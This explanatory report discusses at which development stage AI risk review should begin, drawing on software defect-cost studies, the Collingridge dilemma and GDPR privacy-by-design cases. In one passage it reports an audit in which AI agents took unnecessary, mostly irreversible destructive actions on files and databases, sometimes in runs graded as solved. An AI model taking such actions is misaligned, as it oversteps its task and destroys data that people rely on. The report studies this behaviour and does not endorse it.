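# At which stage of model development should risk review be involved?

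## What are the stages of building a model, and what is a risk review?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at least roughly as capable as the best in existence. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science backed by some thirty governments. Such a model can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It can also help someone attack a network, or delete files that nobody asked it to touch. Companies therefore employ engineers, lawyers and policy specialists to judge the possible harms. These reviewers can join at any point from the planning of the model to just before it goes on sale. The timing affects what they can find out and what they can still change.

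### One model, from plan to retirement

Suppose a company wants to build a new model that can carry out long software projects on its own. The stages of development overlap and teams go back to earlier ones, but the main decisions come in a fairly stable order.

Planning comes first. Managers decide what the model is for, how much computing power to buy, and whether customers will use the model on the company's servers or download it. Reviewers have no model to examine yet, but they can study its predecessor, outside research and the company's ambitions. In *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), Partnership on AI asks developers to forecast a model's intended capabilities before development and to start on a smaller scale. A plan is easy to change until the company signs contracts for chips and commits to a deadline.

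Next the company gathers its data. Staff choose sources and write filters, which can remove duplicates, private information, copyrighted works and passages that contain dangerous knowledge. Reviewers can open a file and ask where it came from and under what licence, but they cannot yet see how it will affect a model. Until training starts, the company can drop a source by doing little more than deleting it, although deleting the data does not undo having obtained it.

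The next stage is pre-training, the first and usually longest training phase, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Bengio and colleagues describe runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During a run, the company can continue, change the mix of data or stop. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises engineers to watch the model's error rate for anomalies, which may mean that someone has poisoned the data. Engineers can also test checkpoints, the copies of the model that they save partway through. But a checkpoint has not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools, so testers can conclude little from a poor score on, say, a hacking exercise. By the end of pre-training, what the model has learned is spread across its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the sure way to remove the influence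 of a data source is to train the model again without it.

Post-training shapes a model's behaviour and skills. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer decides which outputs to reward and which to penalise. At this stage, reviewers see a model that behaves like the eventual product. The team can reverse a mistake by returning to the saved base model and repeating the work, which takes a lot of labour but less computing power than pre-training. It can also stop midway. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and widened its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the risks of developing and testing a model internally, which it says grow with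 the model's abilities.

The next stage is internal deployment. Engineers connect the model to tools, memory and filters, and the company's own staff and systems begin to use it for real work. Managers decide who gets access, which systems the model can reach and who monitors it. Reviewers can now see the model do long, messy tasks that no one would write into a test. Anything the model does to a live system may be permanent, and theft of its weights cannot be undone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that checks before release come too late, because a dangerous model that a company withholds still exists in its laboratory and could leak. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about this stage.

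External deployment, or release, makes the model available to people outside the company. Managers decide who may use it, for what and with which safeguards. Reviewers can now examine the finished system, but results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". How much the company can take back depends heavily on the form of release. It can tighten a filter or cut off access if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download.

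After release, the company continues to monitor the model through user feedback, records of misuse and incident investigations. Evidence about risk is strongest at this stage, and customers have built their own products on the model. The company eventually retires the model, but people can keep using any copies they have downloaded.

### What counts as a review

In a risk review, people responsible for judging possible harms examine a model or a development decision, and their findings can change what the company does next. A memo that arrives after the company has released a model's weights may be good research, but it isn't a review of that decision, because the release can't be undone.

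A test is also different from a risk review. It might show that the model completes seven of ten simulated break-ins, but somebody then has to judge whether seven is too many, how closely the simulation resembles a real network, and whether to carry on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats test results as one input to risk assessment, alongside outside research, expert advice, monitoring of released models and investigations of serious incidents. A company could therefore test every checkpoint automatically and still review the risks late, if nobody with authority reads the results until the week of release.

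Some reviewers can only advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A gate is stricter than advice because the model may not pass that point in development until reviewers have finished and someone has approved. Advice can feed into a gate, as it does where a company bars release until leadership has ruled on the reviewers' findings. Without a gate, advisers who join at the planning stage may see problems early but be unable to act on them.

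Safety reviewers look at what a model can do and what it tends to do, while policy reviewers look at the law, rights in the data and the uses that the company will permit. A policy reviewer can start with a list of data sources and a draft contract, before any model exists, but a safety reviewer needs the model or one much like it. So there may be no single best stage for review, and a company that brings in both groups on the same day has probably brought one in too early or too late.

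A safety case, a term from older industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They complain that AI researchers have adopted the term but only part of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they decommission the system. Much of the writing on frontier AI focuses on the decision to deploy, and treats testers finding nothing wrong as evidence of safety. Feakins and colleagues respond that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and that uneventful test flights are only part of the argument.

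The analogy with aircraft is fair up to a point. Engineers specify an aircraft's parts, but a neural network's internal patterns form during training, so its developers have less to put in the early chapters of a safety case. They can still document their choice of data, their training methods, and whether they decided to use a design whose reasoning people can follow.

### The Collingridge dilemma

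The stages of building a model involve a tension that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow." Croy (1996) recounts his example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. Now anyone can see the pollution, but so much else depends on cars that change is very hard.

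Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to forecast better. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that authors who cite the dilemma often neglect this half of his work. They list the traits that he thought made a technology inflexible, including long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A frontier training run has all of these. Following his advice, the imagined company would save checkpoints, widen access in steps and keep the weights on its own servers.

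Croy objects that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and a company that cannot predict harm at all cannot tell how much to spend on it. He concludes that predictability is a matter of degree. Forecasting the effects of an electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908, because people already knew about cars. Most new models are like the electric car in this respect, because their developers can study a predecessor.

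*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article covering decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that new technologies often carry old risks, which is another reason to doubt the strict form of the dilemma. For example, a new factory process may still emit a familiar pollutant, which regulators can anticipate. The hard cases include technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose models fairly well. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge himself did not consider the problem insurmountable. He was also writing about whole technologies and the societies around them. A single model at a single company is a narrower case, and the company can usually still stop before release.

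The imagined model would carry both familiar and weakly defined risks. Illegally obtained data is a familiar risk, and it can be visible early. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) recounts how a cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded a collection of 196,640 books in early 2021, knowing that others had pirated them. He took at least five million more from another pirate library that June, and the company added about two million in July 2022. The legal problem was visible without a trained model. Staff could also delete a book or a whole category while cleaning a training set. Deletion no longer helped after training because, according to the plaintiffs, whose account the court assumed to be true, each trained model retained compressed copies of the works.

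The court held that training on the books was fair use, but that this did not excuse the pirated library. In July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic must also destroy its copies, according to the Authors Guild. In IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean*, the lawyer Eran Kahana advises companies to decide how they will trace their data while they are still building a model, in case a court later makes them give it up.

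The $1.5 billion can't simply be attributed to late review. The people doing the downloading already knew the facts, and the company kept the files even after it had grown wary, for legal reasons, of training on them. An early review would have helped only if the reviewer had the power to stop the downloads. Even a review at the cleaning step would have come after the downloads, though it could have kept the books out of the models.

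Behaviour in long tasks, by contrast, can't be reviewed until post-training is well under way and engineers have supplied the tools, because a half-trained model cannot manage a long software project. Even then, short tests can miss problems. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, models that act through software tools, on programming, computer-use and science tasks of up to 200 steps. Their safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many came late in a long run, when an agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. Some came in runs that counted as solved, so a grader who checked only the final result would have missed them. The count is uncertain because the researchers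 used AI judges to classify the actions, and the judges disagreed more in this audit than elsewhere in the study.

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty outside the laboratory benchmark. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure, which its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. Reviewers of the next model can use those evaluations before staff get access, which is an example of Croy's point about degrees of prediction.

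### Three meanings of "late review is costly"

People who want reviewers involved early usually say that late review is "costly." They may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

They may mean that a flaw takes more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system, which software engineers call the delayed issue effect. It is a standard argument for "shift left", the practice of moving tests and reviews towards the start of a project, which engineers draw at the left of a timeline. Removing a data source before pre-training clearly takes less effort than training again without it. Finding out whether the pattern holds for flaws in general requires records of comparable repairs at different stages.

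They may mean that fewer repairs remain possible, which a comparison of costs alone would miss. A company that has published a model's weights cannot get them back at any price. A company that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can put a filter in front of it, perhaps quite cheaply, but the filter is a weaker remedy than a model that never learned the material.

Or they may mean that harm occurs before anyone reviews the risks. Anthropic's downloads began two years before the public could use Claude. If an agent deletes the only copy of an experiment during internal use, the damage happens before the release review, and revoking the agent's access afterwards is easy but doesn't recover the experiment. Early review also has drawbacks, including the hours reviewers spend on dangers that never materialise, so even if review does come too late, developers still have to weigh the benefits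 of moving it earlier against those drawbacks.

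## Do software flaws cost more to fix when found late?

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s that flaws take more effort to fix the later they are found (the "delayed issue effect"), because later work builds on earlier work. If a bank's analysts write down the wrong rule for charging interest and notice the same afternoon, they change one sentence. If they notice a year later, programmers may have to change hundreds of lines of code, plus the tests and the user manual. Nobody disputes that this can happen, but people disagree about how often it does and how steeply the effort rises. Published estimates range from almost no rise to a thousandfold.

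### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix when found late, and he published the best-known graph of this effect in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In the graph, the relative cost of correcting an error rises with the phase in which it is found, by about a hundredfold for large projects and much less for small ones. The data came from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, when programmers still used punched cards. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation of the effect to Boehm's book or his related papers. They could not get the original data, and for two of the four underlying studies they could not tell whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

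Boehm, the claim's best-known advocate, later qualified the figure. Boehm and Basili (2001) write in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They also thought good architecture could lower the ratio for large, critical systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

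Many popular articles credit the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" with figures for the relative cost of fixing an error: 1 if it is found during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence for common beliefs about software engineering, tried to find the study behind them. He reports in *Rubric*, a series of research notes, that the institute was an internal training programme at IBM. The figures come from a textbook by Roger Pressman, which cites the notes from a 1981 course, and nobody has found any project data behind them. A 2003 article called the course notes a "monograph" and left out Pressman. In 2006 a writer for a business website stated that the institute "has reported" the figures, in a garbled sentence that contradicts the chart beside it. Bossavit found about 130 web pages and nine scholarly works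 that repeat a distinctive phrase from that sentence.

*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the research institute RTI prepared for NIST, the US standards agency, is another common source. One of its tables gives relative repair costs of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 30 for flaws found at successive stages from requirements to release. The table's title ends with "Example Only," and its figures illustrate RTI's method rather than report measurements.

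RTI's own estimates come from four developers of design software for the car and aerospace industries who answered substantial parts of its questionnaire. They thought that a coding error took 2 hours to fix during coding and unit testing, and 10 hours after release. This fivefold rise rests on what a few people told an interviewer. Their answers also imply that catching every error in the stage where it arose would cut the average repair time from 3.9 hours to 2.4, a saving of 38%. With the better tools that they considered feasible, the saving would be 17%. Both savings are modest because only about 5% of errors remained until release, so even a much longer repair time for those errors adds little to the total.

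Researchers copy weak figures from one another too. Menzies and colleagues checked a NASA report that lists nine estimates of the effect and found that only Boehm's rested on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples. Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, reproduces the same nine estimates, takes their median, and teaches his students that correcting a requirements error during programming costs ten times as much as writing the code correctly from the start. He then reasons that if a quarter of the code an AI writes is wrong, correcting it should cost 2.5 times as much as having people write all of it. That result depends on the factor of ten, which has very little evidence to support it. Berry's table also includes newer studies that do show a rise, with a highest ratio of 6.7 in one from 2016 and between 24 and 27 in one from 2017.

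Bossavit also criticizes Boehm's own evidence. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?*, he argues that the curve misrepresents the few studies behind it, one of which found a 2-to-1 ratio in the opposite direction. In *Diseased disciplines*, he traces a misquoted chart to an author who had admitted that his study did not record repair times accurately and that he had used averages from other studies instead.

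Olwen Morgan (2018) objects to this line of attack in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Morgan argues that a claim without good evidence is merely unproven, and that controlled trials of software projects are difficult and expensive. This is a fair point against anyone who concludes that delay is harmless. But companies have used the effect to justify large investments in new ways of working, which requires some idea of its size.

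### What 171 projects recorded

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on new data from 171 commercial projects run between 2006 and 2014. The teams, mostly in the United States and Mexico, built banking systems, web portals, engineering tools, aviation software and medical devices. A typical team had six people and finished in about two months. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where two of the researchers worked. In this method, developers check their own work against a list of the mistakes they tend to make, colleagues then inspect it, and a trained coach checks the records.

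Those records are unusually detailed. Developers timed each task with a stopwatch tool and subtracted interruptions. A half-hour inspection with three people counted as ninety minutes of effort. For every defect they noted the phase in which someone had introduced it and the phase in which someone removed it, and the researchers took the gap between the two as the delay. They calculated effort as follows:

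effort per defect = time spent on the review, inspection or test ÷ number of defects found in it

This method divides the time spent on an activity by the number of defects found, so a ninety-minute inspection that finds nine defects counts as ten minutes per defect. The total includes meetings and test runs, which developers tend to leave out when they estimate how long a fix took. But the time per defect also rises when a long test finds only a few defects. This is more likely late in a project, so the method probably biases the results towards the delayed issue effect.

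Under the researchers' strict definition of the effect, effort in a late phase had to exceed the total effort in all the earlier phases. If a defect took 10 minutes to fix in each of two earlier phases, it would have to take more than 20 in the third. They also used a statistical ranking to set aside differences that were very small or could easily be due to chance.

The medians, in minutes per defect, barely moved for flaws in design and code:

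| Where the flaw arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Only one increase in repair time was statistically significant. Errors from the planning phase took a median of 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The researchers also checked the slowest repairs, which medians don't show, but the 90th percentile never rose more than threefold either. They concluded that late repairs were not consistently or substantially harder.

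The evidence against a hundredfold rise during development is strong, at least for teams like these, but the evidence against any rise is weaker. Requirements flaws took about two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing as at the first review, but repair times varied so much that the researchers could not distinguish this from noise. Nine in ten requirements flaws caught at the first review took 42 minutes or less to fix, while at least a quarter of those that lasted until system testing took 108 minutes or more. A few late requirements flaws may well be slow to fix even if the typical one is not.

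The data also stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve climbs steeply long before that point, so their data should have shown some of the climb. That answers Boehm, but costs could still jump at release itself, when a repair has to reach thousands of customers. The teams had chosen a demanding process and removed 44% of their defects before they began coding, so a less careful company might leave itself worse problems. The researchers did not record how serious each defect was, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. Thirty-four of the projects involved aviation or medical devices, but the researchers could not draw conclusions about such small groups. They accept that late fixes may still cost more in safety-critical software, in systems with complex architecture and in badly run projects. All of these teams were repairing code, which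 engineers can edit line by line, unlike a trained model.

The study persuaded Wilson (2021), who says in a review that he had taught Boehm's curve for more than twenty years. All four of the undergraduate textbooks he still owned taught it too.

In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Derek Jones, who analyses software engineering data, examines about 7,000 defects from a safety-critical project. Repair time rises roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. A defect found four phases later takes about twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later, and a defect found nine phases later takes about three times as long. Each extra phase adds less time than the one before, whereas the textbook curve gets steeper. The data come from only one project, and Jones had to assume that all phases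 are equally far apart, but the result fits the hints in the larger study.

Another of Jones's objections matters more for the timing of review. People who want to find mistakes earlier tend to forget the cost of finding them, which can be higher at an early stage. Colleagues may not read a requirements document carefully, though they will happily try out a working program. Some coding mistakes show up only when engineers put the parts together. An early review that misses these flaws still takes up people's time.

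In Computer Things' *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), Hillel Wayne tentatively suggests that design problems are the flaws worth looking for early. He cites an analysis by Dewayne Perry, in which the defects that took six days or more to fix included interfering features and unacceptable system-wide performance. Wayne thinks engineers can catch such problems more easily while they are still writing requirements and modelling the system, though he admits that he had not vetted all the papers he relied on. His reading is compatible with the flat medians in the 171 projects, because most defects are quick to fix whenever they are found. It would favour an early review of the few decisions on which everything else depends, with much less attention to the rest.

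### Flaws that someone can exploit

All these figures count developers' effort and leave out the harm flaws do to users. NIST estimated users' losses, including lost data and abandoned transactions, but kept them out of its ratios. Those losses can be very uneven. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. An average over thousands of repairs is a poor guide to those few defects.

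Security flaws are the clearest example of flaws that can do great harm when found late, even if they take no longer to fix. A programmer might need ten minutes to correct one, whether before or after release. But after release, attackers can exploit it until customers install the fix, and the fix does not recover stolen records.

In 2004 Microsoft made security part of every stage of development by requiring most of its products to follow its Security Development Lifecycle. Engineers think through likely attacks while they design a product, avoid certain risky functions when they write the code, run automated checks on it, and pass a final security review before release. Microsoft compared versions of Windows and its database software from before and after the change and counted fewer vulnerabilities in the newer ones.

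That is encouraging, but it does not prove that the lifecycle caused the fall. Microsoft had no comparison group of similar products developed the old way over the same years. The newer versions had different features and left more of them off by default. The counts also include only reported vulnerabilities, so they depend on how hard people looked. And the lifecycle combines early design work with a gate just before release, so even if it caused the whole fall, nobody can tell from the totals which part helped.

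Google's experience with its Android operating system is better evidence, although it supports preventing flaws more than reviewing for them early. Most of Android's vulnerabilities used to come from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, for example by running past the end of a list. The older languages C and C++ largely leave it to programmers to avoid these errors. Rust, a newer "memory-safe" language, rejects most code that could cause them before the program can run. Google kept most of its old code but increasingly wrote new code in memory-safe languages. In 2024 and 2025 it reported that memory errors had become a minority of Android's vulnerabilities. It also reported that its engineers undid changes written in Rust less often than changes written in C++, and spent less time reviewing them.

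A falling share could just mean that other kinds of flaw had multiplied. Google's engineers also chose which components to write in Rust, and may have chosen ones that suited it. But unlike Microsoft's case, this one has a specific mechanism, because the compiler blocks the kind of error that became rarer. The results on undone changes and review time are evidence against the common worry that extra safety must slow developers down. This is the strongest case in software for acting early, and the early action was choosing a tool.

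### Early checks and safe defaults

In many companies, shift left means that developers run security scanners and fill in questionnaires while they write code, where specialists used to test the finished product. Developers complain about too many false alarms from the scanners and about having to do the security team's work without its training or enough time. In 2001, Boehm and Basili asked whether a company that adopts several methods of catching defects early might be paying to remove the same defects three times. In the studies they cite, peer reviews caught between 31% and 93% of defects. The reviews were worse at catching errors that are easier to find by running the program, such as those that arise when several processes run at once.

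Some critics of shift left would rather have safe defaults, meaning tools and settings that make dangerous mistakes difficult to make. A developer who works in Rust, for example, does not have to remember a rule about memory or clear a list of warnings. Boehm and Basili similarly thought that the millions of amateurs then starting to write programs for the web needed tools with the equivalent of "seat belts and air bags."

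Safe defaults only prevent mistakes that engineers already understand well enough to rule out. Rust, for example, does not prevent a programmer from giving every employee access to the payroll. Somebody also has to choose the default, preferably before most of the code is written, because switching languages later means rewriting existing code. A reviewer may achieve more by influencing that choice than by reading every later change.

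Early checking only produces a list of suspected flaws. Someone still has to confirm each one, write a correction, test it and persuade customers to install it. AI models that search code can make the list grow much faster, and unless maintainers can keep pace, they end up with a backlog of known flaws that would help any attacker who saw it. A company that moves scanning to the start of a project but gives nobody time to deal with the results won't fix its flaws any sooner.

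## What has privacy by design shown about early review?

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies that handle personal data in the European Union to build in protection while they are still deciding how a system will work, and to assess risky uses of data before those uses begin. Privacy is therefore one of the few fields in which early review is compulsory and regulators have had years to enforce it. Their cases give a good idea of what happens when protection comes late, but it is much harder to find out how often an early review improves a design.

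### From principles to law

Ann Cavoukian, who served as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, set out privacy by design in the mid-1990s, according to Fordham University's *Privacy by Design*. Under six of her seven principles, designers should prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them, make the private setting the default, embed protection in the system itself, protect data from collection to deletion, let outsiders check what they do, and put users' interests first. The remaining principle is that privacy need not come at the expense of other aims. In *Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian wanted privacy to be part of how organisations set objectives and plan projects, well before anyone writes code. She also expected it to give companies a lasting competitive advantage.

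Article 25 of the GDPR, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), made privacy by design a legal duty. A company must take protective measures "at the time of the determination of the means for processing" and again during the processing. Processing means almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting and storing it. By default, the company may use only the data it needs for each purpose, and it may not make someone's data available to an unlimited audience unless that person chooses to. Lawmakers were less optimistic than Cavoukian about trade-offs, since they let companies consider the cost of protection.

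Article 35 of the GDPR also requires a company to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that companies used to notify regulators of most processing in advance, and regulators checked the risky cases. The GDPR replaced this with self-assessment. Under Article 36, the company must still consult the regulator before it starts if its assessment shows that the risk will remain high despite the safeguards. A company that skips a required assessment or consultation faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

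### One assessment, step by step

Suppose a retailer wants to train a support chatbot on five years of conversations between customers and staff. It could follow the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), a draft form from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until June 2026.

The retailer names the people responsible, gives a planned launch date and states why it needs an assessment. European regulators have listed nine warning signs, and a project with two of them usually needs an assessment. This project has at least two, because it uses data on a large scale and applies new technology. Some customers will also have mentioned an illness, which makes the data sensitive.

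Staff then trace the data from collection to deletion. They identify a legal basis, such as consent, for each purpose, and explain why the project needs each item of data and how long they will keep it. This step alone can change the plan, for example if nobody can explain why a chatbot should learn from customers' phone numbers.

Next, the retailer has to show that the plan would work and that a less intrusive one would not. It might compare the real conversations with invented ones, or with copies that leave out names. It also weighs the benefits against the effects on customers. These comparisons are most useful before training, while the retailer can still easily choose a different dataset.

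Staff rate the risks only after that. Some risks arise even if everything works as planned, such as customers losing control over remarks they made in private. Others arise from accidents or attacks, for example when the chatbot repeats one customer's address to another. Staff rate the likelihood and severity of each risk, add safeguards and then rate the remaining risk. Under the EDPB's form, a risk with extremely serious consequences may be unacceptable however unlikely it is.

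If the retailer has a data protection officer, an adviser the GDPR requires in some organisations, the retailer records the officer's advice and how it followed that advice. It also records customers' views, or why it did not ask for them. Finally, it decides whether to abandon the project, consult the regulator, approve the project, or approve it on conditions. If it consults the regulator, it can expect written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in a complex case.

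The duty to assess arises much earlier for an AI model than for an ordinary product. A shop's website might not process customers' data until the day it opens, but collecting personal data and training a model on it both count as processing. The assessment is therefore due before there is a model to test. At that point the retailer can decide which conversations to use, but it can't know whether the finished chatbot will leak them, so it has to revisit the assessment when the risk changes.

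Developers of general-purpose models might object that they cannot assess uses they have not yet thought of. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) allows for this only in part. Under the opinion, regulators should still expect a developer to say what type of model it is building, what it expects the model to do, and whether it plans to keep the model for internal use or sell it. That seems reasonable, since a developer raising money for a model has presumably told its investors this already.

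### What late discovery has cost

In April 2021 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies in Europe, opened an inquiry into Facebook after journalists reported that a collection of users' data was available online. Bertuzzi reports in *Meta Sanctioned With €265m Over Data Scraping Practices* that the data covered 533 million people in 106 countries and included names, birthdates and phone numbers. Facebook said it had already patched the vulnerability, but the patch could only stop further copying through that route, not retrieve the data already copied.

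The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* examined Facebook's search function and two tools for importing contacts, as they operated between May 2018 and September 2019. In November 2022 the regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €265 million. It found breaches of Article 25, on both design and default settings, according to the EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook "Data Scraping" inquiry*. In 2023 the same regulator fined TikTok, partly under Article 25, over settings that made children's accounts public by default. A reviewer could have objected to that default as soon as it was proposed, without seeing the app in use.

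Neither fine measures the cost of late review. Regulators set fines to punish and deter, and Meta's comes to about €3 for each of the roughly 86 million people affected in the EU, an amount with no obvious connection to their losses. An early review also might not have caught the problem with the contact tools. Italy's data protection authority has punished lateness more directly. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026), in July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000 for several violations, including preparing its impact assessment late. The authority also found weaknesses in the company's protection of minors and its age checks, which a timely assessment should have covered.

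American regulators have gone further and made companies destroy their models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

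Engineers cannot simply remove data from a trained model as they would correct a line of code. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* notes that developers have stressed the technical obstacles to doing so. Suppose that 1 percent of the retailer's conversations came from people whose data it had no right to use. If a regulator orders the model deleted, the retailer also loses what the model learned from the other 99 percent. The loss depends on the size of the model and how much the company has built on it, and hardly at all on the size of the fault.

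This is the best support that privacy law offers for the claim that late review is costly. Unlike in the delayed issue effect, the repair changes, from deleting some files before training to deleting a whole model afterwards. But the FTC's orders concerned fairly narrow systems, and a regulator might hesitate to order the deletion of an expensive frontier model with many customers. The case for checking data early is therefore stronger for larger models, but the threat of deletion may be less credible. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether a measure is proportionate and financially feasible. They can impose a fine or a temporary limit, or have the company erase part of the dataset, and they can take into account the company's own remedies, such as retraining. They can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model where partial erasure is impossible.

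### Does unlawful data taint the finished model?

In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB what should happen to a model if its developer broke the law while training it. The EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024 that this depends mainly on whether personal data remains in the model.

If it does, and the same company goes on to use the model, regulators judge each case on its facts. An order against the original data can also restrict its later use. Companies often justify using data by a "legitimate interest", which they must balance against the interests of the people concerned, and the earlier illegality counts in that balance. If a different company uses the model, regulators should ask whether it made proper checks first, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a violation. One company's failure to review its data can therefore become a problem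 for its customers.

If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, and the earlier illegality should not affect that operation. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, whether by a direct attack or through ordinary questions, is insignificant, and the developer has to prove this with documents.

This last possibility weakens the case for early review somewhat, because a developer that trained on data unlawfully may still be able to make the model lawful to use. But it remains liable for the original violation, and several of the safeguards the EDPB suggests are possible only at the start. A company can leave out websites that hold sensitive material, respect sites that object to automated copying, and let people opt out before it collects anything. Once the model is in use, the company has to rely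 on measures such as filters that block personal data in its answers. The EDPB's analysis is also limited to data that a company had no legal basis to use. It does not cover what happens to the model when a company breaches Article 25 by neglecting data protection at the design stage.

The Italian case against OpenAI might have helped fill that gap. In late 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million. It alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained models without a legal basis and had violated Article 25 by failing to set up age checks. A Rome court suspended the order in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

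The court ruled that Italy no longer had jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognised in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, and the case should then have moved to Ireland. In June 2026, the law firm expected the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. The rules may also change. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a position that would clarify the legal grounds for AI training and allow some use of sensitive data. The European Parliament had yet to settle its own position.

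### Paperwork or power?

Critics of privacy by design complain that nobody can tell engineers exactly what it requires. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, finds stronger support for the idea in Article 25 than in earlier law, but argues that the article is unclear about methods and poorly communicated to the people who build systems. The only measure the article names is pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). What a principle such as "collect only what you need" requires is easy to dispute when the product is a model that improves with more data.

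Vague duties can produce assessments that change nothing. Companies have often been inconsistent in their methods and in what they cover, according to Chambers' *EDPB adopts DPIA template*. They also rate their own risks. The football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35, as Rijo notes. Because the duty to consult a regulator depends on the company's own rating, a company that wants to avoid outside review can persuade itself that the remaining risk is moderate.

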